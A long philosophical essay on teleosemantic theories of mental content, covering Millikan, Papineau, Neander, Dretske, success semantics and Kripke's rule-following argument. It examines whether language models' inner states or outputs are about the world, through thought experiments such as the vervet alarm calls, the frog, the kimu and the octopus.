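# Teleosemantic theories of content and whether they apply to language models

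## What a theory of content must explain, and why language models are a hard case

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing, such as a pattern of activity in a brain, can be about another, such as a cat. According to these theories, a brain state is about cats because of what evolution or learning selected it, or the mechanisms around it, to do. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau worked out early versions in the 1980s, with animals and people in mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a hard case for these theories. A language model writes fluently about cats, and training shaped it somewhat as selection shapes an animal, but it has never had to find food or escape predators. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model, or anything it writes, is about the world, or whether its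 readers supply all the meaning.

### One sentence from three sources

Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, roughly that no consistent list of axioms settles every question about the whole numbers. So the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine this sentence being produced in different ways. In one case, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to a friend. In another, ants wandering across the sand at a picnic happen to trace the words, and in a third, a language model prints them.

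Luke has made a mistake about Peano, whereas the ants haven't made a mistake about anything. Somebody at the picnic could read their trail as English and start thinking about Peano, but the connection to Peano would come from the reader. Luke's text would be false, and false about Peano in particular, even if his friend deleted it unread. The model's version has the same letters in the same order, and it is not obvious whether it belongs with Luke's text or the ants' trail.

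Luke's text has content, and the trail seems to lack it. The content of a state or a sentence is what it represents as being the case. Philosophers usually specify content by a truth condition, which is how things would have to be for the state or sentence to be true. (For perceptions and similar states, "accurate" fits better than "true".) Luke's sentence has the truth condition that Peano proved incompleteness. He didn't, so the sentence is false, but it still has that truth condition. On a cold, bright morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false, so the weather alone can't determine whether a belief is true. A theory of content should explain what makes the first belief about sun and not about heat.

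Some philosophers want finer distinctions than this. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, borrows an example from Quine. The creatures with kidneys may be exactly the creatures with hearts, yet saying that Dolly the sheep has kidneys seems to be a different claim from saying that she has a heart. Teleosemanticists mostly set such differences aside and try to explain the part of content that bears on truth.

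Any theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that doesn't fit the facts. This is hard to do if a belief is about whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat in front of her, but one evening a small fox causes it, so she is wrong. If causes fix content, her belief means that there is a cat or a small fox in front of her, which is true. The same reasoning turns every other error into a truth. Jerry Fodor pressed this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, after the "or".

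According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such a theory must explain both why a state has any content and why it has that content rather than another. Both questions are open for the model's sentence. It may have no content, or its content might concern Peano the man, the word "Peano" and the words that tend to surround it, or what people generally believe about Peano.

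### Meaning on loan

Many things are about something only because people treat them that way. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank because engineers and drivers treat it as showing the fuel level. Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". Speaks calls the needle's kind derived intentionality and contrasts it with original intentionality, which can't be explained by the intentionality of something else.

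Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with its index turned into a system that answers typed questions. On one view, the system is still a tool, and it is about icebergs or Napoleon only because of what its users do with it, even if a naive user might suspect that somebody is in there. Dennett remarks that this view is a persuasive theme and not really an argument.

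Interpreter-independent content is content that a state would have even if nobody read or interpreted it. Some authors call it intrinsic meaning, which can mislead. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses that phrase but allows that the meaning may come from a system's relations to the world outside it. Luke's text has interpreter-independent content, even though he didn't invent the name "Peano" and couldn't have used it without other people.

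Some things must have content that doesn't come from an interpreter. The ink in a book means what it does because of the thoughts of the people who write and read it. If those thoughts also got their content from an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end, and nothing would ever have content. Some content must therefore either have no further explanation or come from a process that isn't itself an act of interpretation.

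In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) mocks the flattering idea that human beings are "Unmeant Meaners" and compares them to a drinks machine. The machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a US quarter, and occasionally when it accepts a worthless slug. If it is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa of the day had the same weight and thickness, quarter-balboas put it into the same state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but a US quarter now counts as the slug. On Dennett's view, which here follows Millikan's, the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing if it got there by accident, rather than because someone in Panama chose it for its ability to detect those coins.

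Few people would dispute that about a drinks machine. Dennett then applies the same rules to people, and holds that a shopping list kept in the head has no more original meaning than one on paper. Fodor and John Searle disagreed. One can agree with them and still accept that a history of selection can distinguish correct responses from mistaken ones, which is the useful part of the example. In Panama, the selecting is done by a franchise holder, who has thoughts of his own. An account based on natural selection doesn't need another interpreter, because natural selection has no thoughts.

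### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants and the noise didn't help them. The selected-effects function of a trait is the effect that explains, through past selection or learning, why the trait is there. Karen Neander defined this more exactly for bodily organs. An organ's function is to do whatever earlier organs of its type did that added to the fitness of the creature's ancestors and so caused selection of the genes for the organ.

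A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what its predecessors did, not on what it can do now. Teleosemanticists use this difference between what a thing is for and what it does to explain error. If Joan's state has the function of occurring when a cat is nearby, a fox can trigger it without changing that function. Her belief is then false, which is the right result. Teleosemanticists disagree about exactly how functions determine contents. On one version, a state's content is the condition under which the responses it prompts succeed.

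Functions can come from processes other than genetic selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists proposals on which learning, conditioning, or the brain keeping some connections and dropping others also counts as selection. Language models have no genes, so a teleosemantic account of them has to rely on one of these proposals.

It also needs a function of the right kind. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because a designer intended it to, and a designer's intention already has content. If a mind's content depended on functions like that, the regress would return. So anyone who uses functions to argue that a language model has interpreter-independent content has to appeal to what training did to the network, not just to what its makers intended. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) grants that natural selection involves no hidden interpreter,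 but objects that teleosemanticists assume a system in which some parts already use what other parts produce. This objection is fair against teleosemantics as an account of how representation first arose, but weaker against it as an account of what fixes content once such a system exists.

### How a language model comes about

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjusts these vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. Finally, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

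Pre-training means training a model to predict the next token of existing text, often trillions of words of it. The text itself supplies the right answer at every step. For a stretch of tokens x₁ to xₙ the model's loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the sum of −log p of each next token given those before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its loss, and one that gave it 0.01 adds about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Truth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. If the training text contains Luke's sentence, the loss on it falls as the model gives those words more probability, false as they are.

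The pre-trained model is good at continuing text and bad at following instructions. Post-training, which uses instructions, human preferences or checkable tasks, makes it into a chatbot. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this feedback differs in kind, because people who rank answers may prefer true ones, so the model can acquire a task beyond likely continuation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because pre-training rewards next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all the finished system does. The inference leaves out post-training, and it mistakes the target that shaped a system for a full description of how the system works. Avoiding the fallacy still leaves open whether the model has content.

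### The dictionary and the octopus

This doubt predates language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program is like someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never gets from a character to a horse. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed tying the basic symbols to the senses through learned or innate detectors, which would, for example, pick out horses from the shapes they cast on the retina.

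Language models work with vectors instead of arbitrary symbols, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this makes no difference by itself, because relating the vector for "horse" to other vectors still doesn't connect it to horses.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this doubt to language models. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and the communicative intents that people use expressions to convey, which lie outside language. They argue that a learner with only text can't work out which intents go with which expressions, because text doesn't include the intents.

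In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph, and an octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and in time it can predict one castaway's replies so well that it cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well, but then the other castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow messages about ropes and nails. When she meets an angry bear and asks what weapon she could make out of some sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

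This forecast has failed. Because language models give sensible answers about catapults, Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that may never get caught. But the philosophical doubt remains. However good the telegrams are, the castaway may be supplying all of their meaning, as the reader does with the ants' trail.

I'd be a mistake, all the same, to take the octopus as settling the matter.

 

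Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn the relation between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words stand in that relation, which they can do even if the system hasn't learned it. Luke might know of Peano only through one false sentence, but his "Peano" still refers to Peano because of the history of the name among the people he got it from. The text that goes into a model has that history too. Bender and Koller also restrict their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accept that data marking how pieces of text relate in meaning may supply more than form. Their conclusion therefore applies much better to a model that has only been pre-trained than to a chatbot.

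*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded in Harnad's sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the related charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without meaning anything. It holds that the charge succeeds only if words get their meaning from links to the world and from speakers' intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the links to the world but reach the opposite conclusion about language models, so the charge must depend heavily on the role of intentions.

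### Inner states, outputs and understanding

The octopus story conflates several questions that need separate answers, including whether states inside the octopus or a model have content and whether the telegrams or the model's outputs have meaning.

Outputs might have meaning even if the states behind them have no content. An n-gram model chooses each word by checking what followed the previous few words in its source text, and if it checks a long enough run of words, it copies out sentences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that such a copy can inherit its meaning from the original through a chain of causes, without human supervision. This doesn't require a table of word counts to contain a state about Peano. A system can also have states with content but no language, as Dennett's drinks machine does if it has a state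 about quarters. Content and linguistic meaning may still be connected, since Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model whose inner states have content of their own can pass meaning on to its outputs.

Neither question is about consciousness or understanding. Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, is forceful because the man understands none of what he reads or writes. Harnad's 2003 encyclopedia article, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, treats grounding and consciousness as two properties. A robot could pick out the things its words refer to, and pass for human for a lifetime, and still might not be conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise attribute content to some language models without claiming that the models know what they mean.

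## Content as the condition that makes a response appropriate

Joan's belief may have the function of occurring when a cat is nearby, but this doesn't explain why its function concerns cats and not, for example, furry shapes. One answer is that the content of a state depends on what the animal does because of it. Papineau (2016) introduces this answer in *Teleosemantics* with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler found that wild vervets run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. According to Papineau, each call represents the circumstance in which the response to it would be appropriate.

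The responses are not interchangeable. Withrington notes in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that climbing a tree protects a vervet from a leopard but makes it easier prey for an eagle.

### From response to content

In Papineau's general schema, a consumer is a mechanism that acts on representations. It responds to a representation R with behaviour B, which has the function of bringing about an end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival and C is the presence of an eagle. The producer's function is to make R when C holds, because that is when the consumer's response will work.

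Anyone who applies the schema has to settle E before C. Looking up is also a good way to admire clouds, and if vervets had evolved to look up for that reason, the call would mean something about clouds. Papineau takes ends to come from past selection. (Success semantics, a related view that goes back to Frank Ramsey, ties truth to success without requiring any such history, so it can allow contents to "swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning assembles by chance.)

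C can't include everything that success depends on. A vervet needs oxygen to escape from an eagle, but the eagle call doesn't mean that there is oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to R count towards its content. Oxygen doesn't count because it is present whether or not any vervet calls. The same reply suits Papineau's theory.

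The producer and the consumer can be two animals or two parts of one animal. A vervet that sees an eagle for itself presumably enters a brain state, which its visual system produces and its motor system consumes. Papineau gives that state the same content as the call, for the same reason.

The schema also stops the regress in which every interpreter needs another interpreter. Papineau keeps the idea that a representation means what its consumer takes it to mean, and says that taking it to mean something is a matter of acting. A vervet that looks up when it hears the call has treated the call as a sign of an eagle. If it did this by thinking "eagle", we would have to ask what makes that thought about eagles. Looking up raises no such question, because looking up isn't about anything. It helps if there is an eagle and wastes effort if there isn't. (Papineau also allows consumers that only produce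 further representations, such as a part of the visual system that builds up objects from edges.)

The terms "producer" and "consumer" come from Millikan. In her version, selection or learning must have shaped the two to cooperate, and representations come in families with a rule that maps each member to a state of the world. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. The rule for their signal is

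splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*

Honeybees use a richer rule, in which the direction and length of part of a dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly off accordingly. A dance can be for a spot that no bee has danced for before and still have content, because selection worked on the whole system and not on each dance separately. This point matters for any creature or machine that constantly produces new combinations.

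To find the rule, Millikan looks at past occasions when consumers' responses helped preserve consumers of that kind, and asks which correspondences between signals and the world explain how the responses helped. She calls the conditions that belong in such an explanation "Normal", with a capital N because they may have been rare. Beavers that dived when there was no danger only wasted energy, so those dives don't help explain why beavers still dive.

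### When most of the calls are false

Suppose that vervets give the eagle call at the slightest excuse, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. Papineau doesn't claim that real vervets are like this, but the case is a good test, because one might expect the call to mean whatever usually causes it. Some invented numbers show why it doesn't. Out of 100 eagle calls, 5 are true. Looking up costs a monkey 1 unit of effort each time, and escaping from an eagle is worth 100 units. The net gain is

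5 × 100 − 100 × 1 = 400

The 5 true calls give a net benefit of 5 × (100 − 1) = 495, and the 95 false ones lose 95. The true calls therefore account for the whole gain and explain why vervets still look up. The call means "eagle", even though it is wrong 95 times out of 100. With these values, looking up would be worthwhile as long as more than one call in a hundred was true.

Papineau gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so. Real vervets also make mistakes. Withrington reports that young vervets give eagle alarms to many birds that aren't raptors and become more accurate as they grow up. It would be odd to say that the call's meaning gradually changes as they improve.

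Philosophers such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that evolution rewards practical success, which is different from truth. A false belief can lead to success. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream, believing that there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey happens to find a pool on the way. Its thirst-quenching system has achieved its end, but the belief had the narrower job of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it failed at that. This seems right, since an insect's camouflage likewise fails at its job if a bird sees the insect, even if a child's laughter then scares the bird off.

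Beliefs that are useful because they are false are harder to explain away. Suppose most people overrate their social standing and benefit because this makes them enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions. It boosts morale, which it does best when it is false, and it guides action. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize, confident of winning, will get the money only if the belief is true. Papineau ties content to the function of guiding action. This reply is reasonable for beliefs, which do guide action, but it wouldn't help with a state selected only for raising morale.

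Another problem is that no single belief ensures success. A hungry man who goes to the fridge relies on a belief that there is food in it, but also on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether he can walk there. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Papineau's solution, which is to apply the schema to whole sets of beliefs and then work out what one belief contributes by comparing different sets that include it. Even then, the man's beliefs could all be true and he could still fail for a reason he has no beliefs about. "Ensures" is therefore too strong, and according to the entry, how to fix the schema is still an open question.

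### The fly, the speck and the food

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly insects. Fodor asks why the brain state that triggers the snap should represent a flying insect and not a small, dark, moving thing. If it represents an insect, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog does not. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant only one.

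The schema allows several answers to what the frog's state represents. Catching dirt does not benefit a frog, which suggests that the state represents the insect. But catching an insect helps only if the frog swallows it, and swallowing it helps only if nutrients reach the blood. By the same reasoning, the state could represent something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients, or even a chance to leave more descendants.

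Papineau's reply uses specific functions, a notion he takes from Neander. A heart has the functions of pumping blood, getting oxygen around the body and keeping the animal alive, but only pumping is its specific function. If oxygen doesn't circulate because the lungs have failed, the heart has still done its job. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it has the function of producing, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. Desires also have specific functions. A desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach keeps the water from doing any good. A belief that guides a thirsty animal is therefore about water, not about whatever would help it survive.

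Frogs don't seem to have desires in this sense. They have separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from looming threats, and lesions to the visual system can disrupt these abilities separately. So Papineau assigns a specific function directly to the prey-catching system, which turns the head and shoots out the tongue. That function is to catch flying insects. If the frog can't swallow or digest what it catches, a different system has failed.

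Papineau argues that the brain state is a component of the system for catching prey, even though that system belongs to a larger one for filling the stomach and a still larger one for feeding the frog. He says we can explain how the larger system works by citing its parts, such as catching and swallowing, without mentioning the brain state. We need to mention it only when we explain how the catching system itself works. He came to this view after 2003, when he had argued that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate.

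The reply relies on two rules that conflict. Papineau excludes nutrients because they come too late in the sequence, and dirt because catching it brings no benefit. But catching a small, dark, moving thing comes even earlier in the sequence than catching an insect, and an insect that the frog can't digest brings no benefit either. Neander, from whom he borrowed the notion, used it to conclude instead that the state represents a small, dark thing. Papineau thinks she went wrong by assuming that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction just because its surroundings are unhelpful. Which of them is right about the content depends on whether a healthy frog that catches dirt has failed at what its prey-catching system is for, as Papineau holds, or has done its part and been unlucky, as Neander holds.

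Specific functions do better with another difficulty, which Withrington raises against Millikan. A vervet gains nothing by running from a leopard that has just eaten, so only leopards that are hungry or have cubs to feed explain why the alarm system evolved. The leopard call would then mean "hungry leopard or leopard with cubs", although vervets can't tell which leopards those are. Millikan answered a similar objection about hoverflies by saying that a state can't represent a feature unless its producer is sensitive to signs of that feature. Withrington replies that the calls did correlate with hungry leopards on the occasions that mattered, and that sensitivity in Millikan's sense requires only correlation. Papineau could answer more simply that the escape system's job is to get the monkey out of a leopard's reach, and a monkey in a tree is out of reach whether or not the leopard is hungry.

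Millikan first suggested that the frog's state represents an edible bug, then frog food, and in 2023, tentatively, just an opportunity for catching and swallowing. Others have proposed "small, dark, moving frog food" and "fly". Dennett is willing to leave the matter indeterminate. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan allows that it is often unclear what exactly selection has selected for, but she considers the unclarity local, with most contents determinate within fairly narrow limits. This describes the frog dispute well, since all the candidates are things in front of the frog, but the candidates for a language model differ much more from one another.

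### Looking to causes instead

Papineau's and Millikan's versions explain a state's content mainly by what the state leads to, so philosophers call them output-based. (Millikan objects to the label because her theory also gives a role to the systems that produce the state.) These versions don't face the disjunction problem in the usual way, because they don't begin with a list of causes and then rule out the wrong ones. On input-based versions, which do begin with causes, a state represents what it has the function of responding to or carrying information about.

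Fred Dretske's version is based on indication. A state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given the state and suitable background circumstances, is certain to hold. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. But it can have the function of indicating a condition and fail to do so, which Dretske counts as misrepresentation.

Dretske tests the idea on marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean means downwards, into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held near them can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria's magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe mud is, but one can equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory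 of Content*, sees a persistent tension in theories like Dretske's between giving states determinate contents and leaving room for error.

Dretske tries to avoid this problem by requiring learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, then its state cannot have the function of indicating a fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic fields or dim light. The requirement would deny determinate content to anything with a fixed, innate detector, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

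Neander's version is more exact. It covers only sensory and perceptual states, and it has two conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer, such as light from C, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C.

The second condition explains why someone who sees a chair represents the chair rather than the light it reflects. Our visual systems respond to the light in order to respond to things like chairs, not the other way round.

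On Neander's account, the frog represents a "small, dark, moving thing". A frog's eyes and brain have never responded to nutritional value as such, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. A healthy frog that snaps at dirt has therefore made no mistake. Neander can still count it as misrepresentation when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Her account can't extend to every kind of thought, because some thoughts, such as those about tomorrow, aren't caused by what they are about.

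### The kimu and the snorf

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two approaches assign different contents. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and the snorf hunt them in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red, along with a tendency to approach red things. Each morning, that kimu and its descendants climb the nearest hill towards the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf.

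An input-based version implies that the state represents red, while an output-based version implies that it represents something like "no snorf this way", because approaching red things helped the kimu only when it took them away from snorf. Pietroski finds the output-based implication absurd. A modern kimu may never have met a snorf and wouldn't recognise one. It would even walk towards a crowd of snorf if someone put a red flag among them.

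Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, so it could never represent food if states could represent only what triggers them. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Her point isn't persuasive, since people climb hills to see sunrises. But the flag doesn't show that Pietroski is right either, because it shows only that red triggers the state, which everybody in the dispute accepts. A kimu would walk towards the flag in the same way whether it had seen red correctly and been unlucky or had wrongly represented the place as safe.

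In a more useful reply, Papineau suspects that people who hear the story imagine the kimu with ordinary eyesight, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If the state did guide many kinds of behaviour with different ends, its content would be the condition that made them all succeed, which might well be redness. But if all the state does is get the kimu away from snorf, "no snorf this way" is a natural reading. So what a state represents depends partly on how many uses it has.

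Withrington thinks that philosophers should rely less on their intuitions about such cases and more on what animal researchers find. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in rolled-up leaves, and their calls from inside guide other group members to the leaf. Roosts protect bats from predators, so an output-based version might take the call to mean that the place is safe, but biologists who study the bats say that the calls convey where the roost is. Withrington therefore combines the two approaches. Among the conditions that normally cause a state, the state represents the one that matters most for the success of the response. On this account the bats' call is about the leaf, the kimu's state is about red, and the frog's is about flies, since living flies normally produce the small, dark, moving shapes.

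| Account | Frog's state | Kimu's state | Is a healthy frog wrong about a speck of dirt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papineau | Flying insect | No snorf, if the state has only one use | Yes |
| Millikan | Frog food | No snorf | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Red | No |
| Withrington | Fly | Red | Yes |

Scientific practice hasn't settled the dispute over the frog. *How Frogs See the World* also judges theories by how well they fit explanations of animal behaviour, and finds that Millikan's theory fails because the content it assigns includes being food but leaves out being small, dark and moving. Withrington agrees that Millikan's theory fails but reads the experiments differently. The researchers describe frogs and toads as recognising small moving things as prey, which favours "fly" over "small, dark, moving thing". This wording is some evidence, though "prey" may just have been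 a convenient label. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments in which frogs treat cardboard cut-outs with a worm's shape and movement just as they treat worms. This suggests that only the shared features guide the frog, but Baker and colleagues still regard the content of the frog's state as a matter of debate.

### Finding the parts in a language model

Applying an output-based version to a language model requires an R, a consumer, a B and an E. Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is", and a pattern of activity in the model's middle layers leads the later layers to make "Canberra" the most probable next token. The pattern is R, the later layers are the consumer, and the shift in probability is B. If E is matching the next token of a text, then C is that the text continues with "Canberra". If E is giving a true answer, then C is that Canberra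 is the capital. In a text by someone who thinks the capital is Sydney, R would be false on the first reading and true on the second, even though the activity inside the model could be exactly the same.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that teleosemantics is broadly compatible with representation in AI systems, because a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training. This is a reasonable case for functions in language models, but it doesn't show that any of the models' contents are about Australia, since the loss in pre-training depends only on tokens.

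Millikan requires a system to have a function and to serve it through a mapping between its inner states and states of affairs outside it, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains. The function must be world-involving, meaning that its fulfilment depends on facts outside language. According to the paper, such a function is hard to identify in pre-training. The paper credits Coelho Mollo and Millière with the suggestion that later training can supply one by requiring outputs to fit the facts.

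A supporter of Millikan might find a mapping to the world even in pre-training. Most people who write about Australia's capital know what it is, so a state that corresponds to the facts usually helps to predict what they write. But a state that corresponds to what people write helps at least as much, and it also helps when they are wrong.

The obstacle for an input-based version is that only tokens reach the model. This alone doesn't defeat the theory, since only light reaches the eye. Neander's second condition requires that the model respond to tokens as a means of responding to something further away. Here the comparison with eyes favours the sceptic, at least for pre-training. Ancestral frogs would have starved if the same patterns of light had reached their eyes but there had been no insects, whereas training on the same text would have gone exactly as it did even if Canberra had not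 been the capital. A defender can point out that the text says "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so the city is part of the causal chain. But a cause further back in the chain counts only if selection favoured responding to it, and success in pre-training requires only a match with the text.

Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests how to find evidence that a model's states are about the world and not just about text. A state that only helped to complete one stock phrase could easily be about the phrase. It would be harder to say that of a state that helped a model answer questions, translate, plan a journey and correct a mistake about Canberra. On an output-based version, the state's content would be the condition that makes all of these succeed, and a fact about Canberra is a better candidate than a fact about any one text.

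Correlations inside a model won't establish content on any of these versions. Researchers have found that as models grow, inputs that are close together in one model's activity increasingly tend to be close together in another's. Some have concluded that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such similarities don't solve the disjunction problem, since they don't explain why a state represents one thing and not another that occurs with it. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. After they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

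Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the states that carry content and explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a form that other parts of the system could use, and states that the system actually uses. To show that a language model uses a state that correlates with a concept, researchers have to intervene on the state and check that the model's outputs change as predicted. Such an experiment can identify R and B but not, by itself, E, because the outputs could change in the same way whether training had selected for likely text or for true answers.

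## Whether appropriateness rests on present dispositions or on history

An experiment on a language model shows what the model does now and what it would do if some inner state were different. On a dispositional account, facts like these fix content, regardless of the system's history. Such an account can keep most of Papineau's schema, including the claim that a state represents the condition under which the response to it succeeds. But Papineau uses past selection to determine the end E, while a dispositional account has to determine it from the system as it is now.

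### Success without selection

Success semantics is the best-known account of this kind. In 1927, Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that this makes the chicken's state a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. On his version, a belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. Nanay (2012) sets out and criticises this version in *Success semantics*.

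Suppose Joan wants to stroke a cat, believes that there is one in front of her and reaches out. She will get what she wants if there is a cat there, so the cat's being there is the truth condition of her belief. If the animal is a small fox, her desire goes unfulfilled and her belief is false. The account allows for error without mentioning evolution or learning.

Whyte's "guarantees" and Papineau's "ensures" are both too strong, because someone whose beliefs about the cookies in a cupboard are all true may still find it locked. Whyte answers that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If the extra belief is just what people need in order to be motivated, it may be only the belief that the action has a chance, and its truth guarantees nothing. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the account is true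 by definition and uninformative about content. Nanay therefore applies the idea only to the simple states that directly guide bodily movements, not to beliefs in general. That is closer to Ramsey, who explicitly left out beliefs that people express in words. The dilemma is convincing, but it doesn't favour a historical account, since Papineau's schema has the same gap.

A second option is to keep functions but make them forward-looking. On another of Nanay's proposals, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A vervet's looking up would then have the function of avoiding eagles because it would help the monkey survive, regardless of whether it helped the monkey's ancestors.

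Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, makes two objections to functions based on present dispositions. The first is that almost any behaviour would help in some circumstances. A vervet that looked down when it heard the eagle call might notice a hole to hide in, and the cartoon character Mr Magoo survives because his blunders happen to turn out well. Unless something determines which circumstances count, every trait has far too many functions, and the natural choice is the circumstances in which the trait evolved. The second objection is that a future benefit can't explain why the monkey looks up now, whereas a past benefit can. The first objection seems more serious, because someone who only wants to know what a state represents may not need to explain why the state exists. Applying such functions to a language model would also require someone to choose a substitute for fitness,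 such as staying in service or scoring well in further training.

### The pupil who forgets to carry

Both routes have to deal with an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She says 125. Kripke asks what makes it the case that she has always meant addition by "+", and not "quaddition":

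x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Her past answers fit both. A dispositionalist says that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125 and not 5.

Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, distinguishes three objections that Kripke makes to the view that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. Dispositions don't cover every case, since some numbers are too long for anybody to add. They concern what a person will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. And people are disposed to make mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. As in the disjunction problem, if his dispositions fix what he means by "+", he means some other function that gives 115 for these numbers, and his answer is correct.

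The pupil can give the wrong answer even in good conditions, when he is rested and has checked his work. If he learned the wrong method, he will check with that method and say 115 again. Requiring the right method as one of the good conditions assumes what the account was meant to explain, because the method is right only if he means addition. Counting his answers doesn't help either, because errors can outnumber correct responses, as they do among the imaginary vervets that call "eagle" at clouds.

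Defenders of dispositions reply that the same argument would show that a cup packed in foam isn't fragile, because it won't break when it falls. The pupil may likewise have a disposition to add that something masks. But the comparison works when the interference comes from outside, as the foam does, and the pupil's faulty method is part of him. The same goes for a neural network. If a model answers "Canberra" to a question and "Sydney" when the question contains a spelling mistake, both answers come from the same weights, and nothing in the weights marks either answer as the result of interference.

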